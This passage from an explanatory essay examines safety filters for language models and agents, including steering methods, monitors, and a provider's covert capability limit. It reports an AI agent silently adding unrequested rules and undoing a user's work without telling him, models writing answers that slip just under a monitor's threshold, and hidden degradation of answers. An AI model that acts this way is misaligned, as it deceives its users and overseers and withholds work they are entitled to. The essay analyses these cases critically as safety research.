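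A developer who trains a model only to avoid being blocked may therefore make things worse, since the model can learn to write answers that fall just below the threshold. Ball and Haupt instead rewarded four models for answers that the monitor could judge confidently. With the filter in place, all four produced less harmful output, and none became clearly less helpful. But the reward also favors plainly harmful answers, because the filter will catch them. They tested the models only with a filter, and without one, a model might be more dangerous than it was before the training.

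Output filters can also be too lenient towards answers that merely look like refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that several guard models, which are classifiers for harmful text, were more likely to pass a harmful reply if it contained refusal wording. The paper attributes this to training data in which refusals were almost never labelled harmful. A developer who adopts partial answers should therefore test the output filter on replies that decline part of a request and then reveal too much.

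### Steering word by word

A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. A candidate's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. A filter can adjust the scores before the model picks a word. Pandya and colleagues use this rule when their guardrail writes text:

new score = base score + β × safety score

The designer chooses the steering strength, β. Suppose word A has a base score of 2 and a safety score of −1, while word B has a base score of 1 and a safety score of +1.

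| β | New score of A | New score of B | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 4 | −2 | 5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Steering makes the dangerous word less likely but never impossible. If an answer involved ten independent choices like this one, the chance of at least one dangerous word would be 96% with β = 1 and about 1% with β = 4.

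Strong steering does more damage than weak steering when the safety score is wrong. If the scorer rates the word "kill" as unsafe, strong steering will replace it even in a command for ending a program, and the user will get a command that doesn't work. After a refusal, the user would at least know to look elsewhere.

Early versions of word-by-word steering badly damaged the text. *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (2024) reports that average perplexity for GPT-2, a small early model, rose from 5.6 to 29.0 with one steering method and to 69.3 with another. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Some increase is unavoidable because steering selects words the model rated less likely, but a twelvefold rise suggests very unnatural writing.

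### Steering inside the model

Newer methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The simplest version adds the same adjustment every time. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a test of this on Llama-3.1-8B, using an adjustment that pushes the model towards refusing. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 48% to 100%. But the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 81% to 65%.

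The paper's own method learns an adjustment that is close to zero for harmless prompts. With it, the same model resisted 92% of attacks, answered 91.2% of the harmless prompts and scored 84% in maths. When the method acts, though, the user gets an ordinary refusal, so steering a model is not necessarily gentler for the user.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues also found that selective adjustments do less damage. They told two models to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to counteract this by adjusting the models' activations. One method pushed the activations equally at every word. The two selective methods changed them only where they were on the wrong side of a learned boundary. One of these would, for example, move a word's activations from three units on the wrong side to three units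 on the right side. All three methods largely restored honesty and compassion, but the uniform push reduced the models' general abilities most and made them repeat themselves in long conversations. One selective method also reduced Llama's abilities when steering it towards honesty.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply the barrier rule from control theory to activations. They train a small network, b, to be positive for activations typical of safe answers and negative for those typical of unsafe ones. When b is negative, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies

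rate of change of b ≥ −α × b

The same condition governed the car approaching a wall, but α has a different effect here. The car's filter acts while its safety measure is still positive, so a larger α makes it act later. BarrierSteer acts once b is negative, so the condition forces b to rise, and a larger α makes it rise faster. If b is −2, it must rise by 0.2 at the next word with α = 0.1. With α = 1, it must rise by 2, which would bring it back to zero in one step.

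The table shows results for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. The attacks are ones that adapt to the defence.

| Setting | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| α = 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| α = 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

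Tran and colleagues use α = 0.01 and report that it keeps the models' abilities close to their original level. This roughly holds for the three other models they tested, but this model lost almost half its maths score. With α = 1, the filter makes the model refuse three quarters of harmless prompts, so it is no less intrusive than a strict refusal filter.

The mathematics guarantees only that the activations move towards the region where b is positive, so harmful text can still get through if b has learned the wrong boundary. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes another approach, which steers the model through one adjustable token added to the start of each prompt. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proves that a filter can keep a toxicity score a fixed distance below its limit. The proof covers an idealised model, and the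 paper makes no claim about deployed ones.

### Predicting where an answer is heading

BarrierSteer acts only once the current activations look unsafe. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, instead train a value function to predict whether an answer will turn offensive later. Their filter leaves the model alone unless the predicted safety falls below a threshold. It then tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the best prediction. On average, the more cautious of their two versions gave warning 7 to 10 tokens (words or parts of words) before the offensive text.

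Karnik and Bansal call this a least-restrictive filter, but their value function, V, differs from the one in control theory. In control theory, V for a car is the closest it will come to the wall if it does everything possible to stop. Karnik and Bansal's V estimates how close an answer will come to being offensive if nobody intervenes. A car filter built this way could start braking as soon as the driver's present course led to the wall, even if there was plenty of room to stop.

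It would also interrupt many harmless answers. With Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of answers that would turn offensive but wrongly flagged 25% of the others. On one test set, where 14% of the model's answers turned offensive, those rates imply that about 60% of flagged answers would have been harmless without intervention.

On prompts that had led to offensive answers, steering made between 54% and 85% of the new answers inoffensive, depending on the model. But the answers were less closely related to their prompts than those from two older steering methods. In one example, a passage that asked the reader to imagine being the victim of a violent crime became one about imagining being "a 5000mm snowstorm".

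Karnik and Bansal used the same offensive-language classifier to help train the filter and to measure whether it had succeeded. A polite explanation of how to extract a poison would therefore count as safe. They acknowledge that their tests cover only offensive language, and they suggest that smoother correction rules could make the text more coherent.

### Recovery for agents

An agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause a crash, so Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard, a filter that replaces a dangerous action instead of just blocking it. In their simulation, the car has no brakes, and a language model reads a description of the road and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight.

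ReGuard uses one small language model as both monitor and fallback. For each possible action, the model estimates how close the car would come to an obstacle or road edge if it then drove as safely as possible. Suppose the estimates are −0.5 for left, 0.4 for straight on and 1.2 for right, where a negative number means a crash. ReGuard steers right if the agent proposes left, but it lets the agent go straight on, even though right would be safer.

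The model learns these estimates through repeated practice in the simulator, using a version of the Bellman equation from control theory. Because the monitor's estimates assume that the fallback will take over, the monitor learns to act while the fallback can still help.

A monitor and fallback trained separately did much worse. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to predict whether an agent's next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a fallback that drove very well when it controlled the car throughout. The pair completed hardly more journeys than the agents did without a filter, because the monitor often detected danger too late for the fallback to steer away.

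When ReGuard chose every action itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The comparison favours ReGuard because it had been trained in the simulator, while GPT-5 had only written instructions. A version of ReGuard with exact information about the car's surroundings reached 85.2%, so working from a written description lowered its success rate fairly little.

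ReGuard also completed the most journeys when it served as a filter on three other language models. Llama Guard without a fallback stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had the fewest failures but completed no more journeys than the unprotected agents. A stopped run counted as unfinished rather than as a failure, even though a real car would still have been heading for the obstacle.

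ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates how well its fallback can prevent crashes. Its monitor rejected only 56% of the actions that would lead to a crash even with the fallback in control, so the safety guarantees from control theory do not apply to ReGuard.

The evidence from shopping is weaker. An agent had to bring a shopping cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model ReGuard was based on succeeded with five. A difference of two carts could easily be due to chance.

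This experiment also shows how a successful recovery can spoil the task. ReGuard's safety measure was the budget minus the cart's total, so it did not account for which items the user wanted. A filter like this could keep someone under budget by removing the present they had come to buy. In a real shop the agent could usually wait and ask the user, which would be safer than guessing. Recovery is most useful when waiting is dangerous, as it is in a moving car.

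Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a driver, played by another language model. ReGuard was given the correct steering direction and only had to persuade the driver to follow it. Its advice raised the share of safe journeys from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who responded only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to stress the danger to this driver and put its instruction in capital letters, and it gave advice at 72% of steps. The simulated driver will keep responding to urgent messages, but a person who got them that often would probably start ignoring them, as drivers and programmers do with other frequent alerts.

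All of this training depends on a simulator that reliably detects harm. Engineers can build one for a car on a road with obstacles, and perhaps for a shopping site. Nobody has one for what a stranger will do with an explanation of a toxin, so a chatbot filter has to evaluate the answer rather than its consequences.

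## Interventions the user cannot see

A steered or partial answer can look exactly like an ordinary one, so a provider can limit what a model does for someone without that person finding out. Anthropic did this deliberately for two days in June 2026.

### Fable 5's hidden limit

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it listed the subjects that the classifiers covered in its launch post and promised to tell users whenever a request went to Opus 4.8. It described one other safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and risks. Under this safeguard, Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train a large model or designing the chips it runs on. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reprints the system card's passage on this safeguard.

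Anthropic named three methods that users would not see. Prompt modification changes the text the model reads before it answers. Steering vectors push the model's activations in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of trained numbers that alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

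The card gave reasons for the limit but none for hiding it. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain people who ignore the terms, which a ban mostly doesn't.

Criticism began within hours, and Goldman (2026) quotes several of the critics in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

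Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. Flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for biology. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand probing. Hidden ones could be narrower, which had let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". It called this the wrong trade-off and warned that false positives might now increase. A commenter on the essay reported what looks like a false positive, a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice.

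Fable 5's visible filters triggered in up to 5% of sessions. The hidden limit was far rarer and could have affected at most 0.6% of sessions, assuming 20 exchanges per session. Yet *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a post that described the reaction as the angriest its writer had ever seen from AI researchers.

Concealment was only part of the reason. The limit also affected people who build AI models, who are unusually vocal online and had reason to suspect a commercial motive. The response of Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, helps somewhat to separate the two causes. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that the visible filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and accused the company of misleading users with the hidden one. After the reversal, he wrote that it addressed a key concern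 but had not fully restored his trust. Willison still wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### The argument for hiding it

Anthropic's explanation depends on four claims: that the withheld help could do serious harm, that people who want that help will probe a visible filter, that a hidden filter can therefore be narrower, and that a narrow filter places little burden on users.

The claim about harm is hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic admitted uncertainty about it, and the company profits if its rivals' models are worse. A company that blocks questions about pathogens has no comparable motive. Even if the harm were enormous, it would only justify a limit. A visible switch to Opus 4.8 withholds much the same ability, so the other claims have to justify keeping the limit secret.

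Probing is a real problem, because anyone trying to get round a filter can see from a visible response whether an attempt has worked. The essay asks why Anthropic then hid only this limit and not the ones on biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible answer is that hidden limits would do more damage there. If a model quietly overlooked weaknesses in a security team's software, the team might leave a hospital's network open to attack. The same objection applies to AI research, although a bad answer there usually does less harm.

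Another commenter on the essay argued that a well-funded group would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, leaving only ordinary users deceived. Someone replied that a group that had never seen Fable 5's full ability would have nothing to compare those answers with. The reply is more convincing for open-ended research advice than for code, where a developer can measure how fast a program runs and compare it with another model's version.

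The claim about narrowness may well be true, but the published figure doesn't establish it. The 0.03% is the share of traffic that Anthropic expected to limit, and we can't tell from it how much of that traffic was harmless. In a million requests, the filter would limit about 300. If half of those were harmless, the people who sent them could not report the mistake, because they would not know about it. By contrast, anyone could see the visible filter's mistake over "What is protein?", and that mistake soon disappeared.

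Anthropic's staff could catch some errors by reviewing flagged requests, but they would still be guessing at what the user was trying to do and would have less pressure to fix the errors they found. According to the essay, a hidden filter could also grow in scope without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic's consumer terms would have allowed considerable growth, since they forbid using its services to develop competing products, including by training any machine-learning model.

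Each false positive may also do more harm when the filter is hidden. A researcher who sees a notice can take the question to another model, but without one may spend weeks and a lot of computing time on a training plan that the filter has weakened.

Anthropic gave speed as a reason for hiding the filter and then for making its replacement broad. According to Anthropic's *claude fable 5* (2026), the revised card, the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It could instead have released the model later with a visible, narrow filter. Concealment was therefore necessary only if the delay would have done more harm than the secrecy did.

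### Doubt about untouched answers

Once people know that a hidden filter limits some answers, they may also doubt answers it never affected. The claim that a narrow filter does little harm leaves out this doubt, because it is based only on the requests the filter limits.

Suppose 3% of all requests concern machine learning, and the limit affects 0.03% of all requests, all of them about machine learning. The limit then affects 1% of machine-learning requests. Suppose also that every limited answer is poor, and that 10% of the others are poor because the model made a mistake. Out of 1,000 answers about machine learning, 10 are poor because of the limit and 99 because of model mistakes. A researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell which caused it, although the chance that it was the limit is only about 1 in 11.

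The cost of this doubt can easily exceed what narrowness saves. Let c be the cost to a user of a visible switch to a weaker model, and d the cost of doubting an answer, for example by checking it twice. Suppose the visible filter has to be ten times as broad. In 10,000 requests, it costs users 30c. The hidden filter costs 3c for the requests it limits, plus 300d if users doubt every answer about machine learning. It is the worse choice when

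3c + 300d > 30c

which means when d is more than 9% of c. These figures are invented, and they generously assume that a hidden limit does no more damage than a visible one. They still suggest that a little distrust, spread over many users, can outweigh a large difference in false positives.

Some of this distrust appeared immediately. The essay's author and several friends in AI safety research became very hesitant to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether their work would trigger the limit. Research on training models to be safe uses much the same methods as research on training them to be more capable.

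Hidden limits also damage evaluation. Testers could separate Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's by searching the logs, but a limit that leaves the same model in place and records nothing would make a low score on AI research tasks impossible to interpret. The confusion would be worse for people who study misaligned models. Anthropic lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm. An outside researcher who caught Fable 5 doing suspiciously weak work for another developer would not know whether the cause was misalignment or the safeguard.

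The methods can also have side effects that a user would struggle to identify. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, the version of the model for vetted partners. It says the limit it launched caused no increase in apparent distress.

### The accusations of November 2026

Doubts persisted for months after the limit ended. On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly three million views. Another developer, Astropulse, presented a comparison of two image models trained on his own work as evidence of sabotage. The one built with Claude had run for 24,000 training steps and the one built with Google's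 Gemini Neon for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and said that removing Claude's changes made his software 1.6 times faster.

This is weak evidence of sabotage. A single comparison cannot distinguish deliberate damage from a bug or poorly chosen settings, and a rival model's reading of the code does not show why Claude wrote it. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work and does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use. He attributed some reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) notes that no formal company statement backed his posts.

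Users cannot easily check such a denial, and Anthropic had previously done what it was now denying. Screenshots of the original system card were circulating again as though they described the current model. Arbus called the hidden limit of June a mistake, but after those two days developers could readily blame a hidden limit for any bad code that Claude wrote.

Arbus also disclosed that Anthropic had restricted some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, including writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. This left it about as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5. Unlike a runtime filter, this kind of limit weakens the skill for everyone, so there is no moment at which a notice could appear, and users depend entirely on the provider to tell them beforehand.

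### When a gentle change becomes deception

Not every unannounced change is dishonest. The child in Bajcsy and Fisac's example is not told that a filter specified the microwave-safe bowl, but can still prepare the food, and do so more safely. Writers and editors routinely make similar choices about what to include.

A change to an answer is deceptive when it works against the user's goal and the answer still looks like the system's best effort. Suppose a parent asks how much of a plant toxin is dangerous, and the chatbot gives a vague paragraph about symptoms. If it adds that it has left out the amounts, the parent knows to call a poison centre for them. Otherwise, the parent may conclude that nobody knows. The partial answers that people rated fairly well in the study by Zheng and colleagues didn't mention that anything had been left out, so people may have liked them partly because they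 didn't realise what was missing.

The two largest American developers have both published rules against this. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it is dishonest to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining. Companies that build products on Claude are not allowed to turn this protection off, because users need to know when to seek help elsewhere. A 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, said that a model should not provide a different level of service from the one requested without being transparent about it.

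The constitution governs Claude's conduct, but Anthropic imposed the June limit on Claude. A steering vector can make a model worse at a task without the model choosing to hold back, so Claude may not have broken the rule. This makes little difference to the user, who gets the same poor answer and false impression either way. Anthropic had in effect done what its own rules forbid Claude to do and forbid business customers to request.

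The intention behind a hidden change matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't restore what the user has lost. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said that Claude had silently added rules to his company's product to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. By his account, the agent seemed to accept an instruction, then later undid the work without reporting it. Anthropic would call this overcaution, and many people objected to the product itself. If the account is accurate, Claude should have refused openly, which would have respected those objections and let Kozloski know what his software did.

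A filter that misleads people with bad intentions will also mislead innocent users, because it usually cannot tell someone planning a poisoning from a nursing student. The poisoner has no right to a chatbot's best effort, but a refusal would deny help to both of them without giving either a false belief.

### Nudges and open prohibitions

Philosophers have had a similar argument about governments. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), define a nudge as a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, who can still buy cake. Thaler and Sunstein argue that this respects people's freedom more than a ban does, and that some influence is unavoidable because the cafeteria has to arrange the food in some way.

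Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that a nudge can reduce a person's autonomy without reducing their freedom. It may leave all their options open but weaken their control over their own deliberation, if it works through a flaw in their reasoning instead of giving them reasons. An open prohibition can threaten autonomy less, because the person it restricts still understands the situation and can object. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), goes further and defends outright bans on some harmful choices, partly because she considers nudges manipulative.

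A warning or a safer default setting is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. Fable 5's hidden limit was not a nudge, because the user could not opt out and get the full answer. It removed an option, as a ban does, without telling the user. Even people who strongly support nudges therefore have little reason to prefer it to a refusal.

Thaler and Sunstein consider a similar case, in which a government announces in advance that it will use subliminal advertising for worthy ends, such as reducing heavy drinking. They still object, because people cannot monitor an influence they cannot see. By the same reasoning, describing the June limit in a system card did not make it acceptable.

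The comparison is limited because most of this debate concerns policies meant to benefit the person they influence, while Anthropic's filter was meant to protect other people from what the user might build. Protecting others is a much stronger reason for restricting someone, but it does not by itself justify hiding the restriction. That requires a further argument that openness would defeat the restriction's purpose.

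Telling cooperative people about an intervention may barely weaken it. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015) by telling people that a form about end-of-life care had a preselected option meant to influence them. The option still influenced them about as much. Someone trying to get past a filter will make more use of such a notice, so the result applies better to warnings and safe defaults than to limits on dangerous help.

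### How much to disclose

Luc Bovens, in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), distinguishes between disclosing a type of influence and disclosing each use of it. A provider can also disclose its reasons. Each further disclosure helps both honest users and people trying to evade the filter.

| What the provider discloses | What an honest user can do | What someone evading the filter learns |
|---|---|---|
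| That the policy exists | Avoid the product for that kind of work | That there is a filter |
| Each intervention | Discount the answer, report a mistake or go elsewhere | Whether an attempt worked |
| The reason for each intervention | Clear up a misunderstanding or remove its cause | What the monitor detected |

In its original card, Anthropic disclosed only that the policy existed, in a place few customers would read. After the reversal, it disclosed each intervention and also gave developers using the API a reason.

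Bovens thinks a watchful person should be able to detect every government nudge, even one the government does not announce. Anthropic could not have met that standard while keeping the hidden limit, which was meant to go undetected.

Less immediate disclosure might preserve some of the benefit of secrecy. A provider could tell customers at the end of each month how many of their requests it had limited, which would reveal much less about any single attempt. It could also let independent auditors inspect the flagged requests and publish the share that were harmless. Neither would help a researcher who had already acted on a weakened answer, but auditors could detect whether the filter had begun limiting requests outside its stated purpose.

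## When a limit should be absolute, and who may lift it

A limit is absolute for a user if nothing the user does while working with the system will lift it. Speed assistance in European cars is not absolute, because the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator. A chatbot that always refuses to help make a nerve agent, whatever reason the user gives, has an absolute limit. Someone other than the user may still be able to lift such a limit. For example, a provider may give a vetted laboratory a version of the model with fewer filters.

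### The argument for absolute limits

The argument has four premises:

1. Some harms are catastrophic or impossible to undo.
2. The person using the system may be the one trying to cause the harm.
3. Partial help may be enough to cause it.
4. A limit that anyone can lift protects little.

If all four are true of some kind of request, the provider should refuse it and leave the user no way round the refusal.

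One objection is that a block can also do serious and permanent harm. In its post on biology safeguards, Anthropic mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that stopped such work could leave patients untreated, and nobody would know what they had missed. Under the cost rule, this harm counts against blocking, so an absolute limit is easiest to defend where the blocked activity has little honest use. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for prohibiting certain cybersecurity uses, including some that aren't catastrophic, such as defacing websites, because they mostly help attackers far more than defenders.

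It is also true of almost any request that the user *may* be an attacker, and most users are not. The provider needs evidence that separates the two groups:

new odds of harm = old odds × (share of attackers who would show this evidence) / (share of honest users who would)

Suppose the odds that a request is harmful are 1 in 1,000, and the filter blocks anything above 1 in 10,000. If 80% of attackers and 40% of honest users say they are authorised, the claim doubles the odds to 1 in 500. But if 60% of honest users and only 0.6% of attackers could pass an identity check, passing it lowers the odds to 1 in 100,000. The provider could then reasonably lift the limit for people who pass the check, while ignoring what other users say about themselves.

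Partial help is most dangerous when the user already knows nearly everything. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, and an expert has a 90% chance of managing each of the first nine but a 10% chance of managing the last. The expert's chance of success is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%. An answer that raises the chance at the last step to 90% raises the chance of success to about 35%. For a beginner with a 10% chance at every step, the same answer would raise the chance of success from one in ten billion to nine in ten billion.

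However, withholding partial help achieves little if people can easily find it elsewhere. Anthropic therefore tries to stop Fable 5 only from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A trick that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same trick would score zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale. A limit based on this reasoning should end when other tools can provide the same help.

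Limits that guard against mistakes seldom need to be absolute. A limit that anyone can lift still helps prevent mistakes, though it does little to stop people who mean to do harm. If a car's accelerator pushes back above the speed limit, a driver who has misread the limit will often slow down, but someone speeding on purpose will find the resistance only a minor nuisance.

### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft makers have disagreed since the 1980s about when a limit should be absolute and who may lift it. In a modern airliner, a computer reads the pilot's controls and moves the control surfaces. Software in that computer, called flight envelope protection, keeps the aircraft within safe speeds, angles and forces.

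The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full protection of this kind. In normal operation, its pilots cannot exceed 2.5 g, bank more than 67 degrees or stall the aircraft by raising the nose too far, whatever they do with the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls push back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can hold the steeper turn by pushing harder. An Airbus crew can also get past the limits by switching to another "control law" with fewer protections, though most pilots would not want to try this in an emergency.

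Airbus argues that a hard limit lets the pilot react at once. A pilot who hears a ground warning can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest safe climb, without having to feel for the point where the aircraft would stall. When US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines, the captain could pull fully back just above the water without risking a stall. But American investigators found that the software also kept the aircraft slightly below the highest wing angle normally available to it.

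Critics of hard limits point to China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 the Boeing 747 rolled out of control over the Pacific and fell to about 10,000 feet. The crew recovered by pulling more than 5 g, about twice the design limit, and damaged the tail in the process. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have made recovery much less likely. Airbus replied that its software would have prevented the fall.

Both arguments are plausible, and single accidents cannot settle which is right. Comparing the two makers' overall accident rates cannot settle it either, because their aircraft differ in many other ways. In both designs, the software serves the same goal as the pilot, and the dispute is about which of them is more likely to be wrong.

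### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much damage a forceful correction can do when its sensor is wrong. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with the trim switches on his control column. MCAS could push again about five seconds after he released them. This back-and-forth happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar fault in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

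MCAS was not an absolute limit, since pilots could counter each push and turn the system off with two switches. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and bypassed a feature of earlier 737s that stopped automatic trim when the pilot pulled back on the column. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. After they restored electric power to the trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override helps little if users don't know what they are overriding or no longer have the strength or time to do it.

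Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stops acting if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and the pilot can always counter the push by pulling on the column. Suppose each sensor fails on 1 flight in 100,000, independently of the other. The original design would act on a false reading in up to 1 flight in 100,000. The revised design would switch itself off in about 2 flights in 100,000. It would act wrongly only if both sensors failed in the same way, which would happen in fewer than 1 flight in 10 billion.

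Hard limits are vulnerable to bad data too. In 2008 one of the three data units on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false readings, and the flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first this had no apparent effect. More than 100 people were injured, but the aircraft landed safely.

Designers of a weapons filter cannot apply Boeing's remedy directly. If the filter stopped acting whenever two classifiers disagreed about a request, an attacker would only have to fool one of them. The cautious choice is to block a request when either classifier flags it, but this adds false positives. It may also add little protection, because monitors often miss the same requests, as Karne found.

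### Prescribing alerts that doctors could barely override

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops, which usually need only an acknowledgement, from hard stops, which block the order or require a serious step such as consulting a pharmacist. Doctors ignore many of the milder alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that they override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

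In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a firmer version at two Philadelphia hospitals. Their alert appeared when a doctor ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The alert, which Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

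Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194) with the nearly hard stop, and after 13.5% (20 of 148) with the usual practice. The hospital's review board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that a control group would be unethical. After six months the board stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people", perhaps referring to the delays themselves.

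If the usual practice had applied to the 194 alerts, clinicians would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The firm alert therefore prevented about 85 more risky combinations, but it caused four delays, about one for every 21 combinations prevented. Assuming a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the alert did more good than harm only if more than about 1 in 21 of those combinations would have caused a serious bleed. The trial didn't measure bleeding, and four delays are too few for a precise estimate.

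The alert appeared only about once for every six clinicians over the whole trial, so alert fatigue does not explain the delays. More likely, a few patients were exceptions and the alert made it hard to treat them. The hospitals kept using a call from a pharmacist, which allowed far more combinations through but let someone with relevant knowledge judge each case. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reasons.

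According to TechTarget, a wider review by Powers and colleagues (2018), *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing with users and checks for possible harm. In one of the studies it covered, the researchers thought clinicians had accepted the hard stops because they were rare. F-16 pilots said something similar about automatic pull-ups.

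### How far the evidence from driving carries over

A car's filter usually protects the driver, among others, but a language model's filter doesn't protect a user who wants a recipe for a poison. The racing drivers' satisfaction with frequent corrections therefore generalizes only to language-model users who share the filter's aim, such as a programmer whose agent is about to delete the wrong folder. Doctors also share the aim of the alerts they receive, even though those alerts protect their patients.

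Unlike text, steering also varies continuously. Turning the wheel two degrees less is nearly the same action and may be slightly safer, but halving the dose in a medical answer makes the answer wrong. The barrier rule's smallest sufficient correction therefore has no general equivalent in text. A partial answer comes closest, but using one would need support from tests of chatbots, because the driving experiments tested nothing similar.

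The danger to a car is close and measurable, but somebody might misuse a chatbot's explanation of a pathogen a year later, and the provider's last chance to act is before sending it. A last-resort override therefore suits agents better than chatbots, because an agent's payment or deletion happens at a definite moment and a filter can wait until just before it. However, refusing is usually much safer in a conversation than in a moving car.

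The findings that carry over best concern people's attention and learning, which depend less on the machine. Pilots misjudged which mode was active, and so did some users of ChatGPT and Codex. Drivers learned how little they had to do to stop a reminder, and an attacker has a stronger motive to learn what gets past a classifier. Testers of Claude Code approved more dangerous commands as the prompts piled up, which is direct evidence that frequent requests wear people down. The lesson of the 737 MAX also carries over, because any strong correction can do harm when the monitor that triggers it is wrong.

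The effect of losing a filter is less certain. Drivers who had used strong steering guidance strayed further when it failed, and programmers who rely on a filter might likewise become careless without one. The steering result is a reason to test this, but we can't use it to predict the size of the effect.

### Who may lift a limit on a language model

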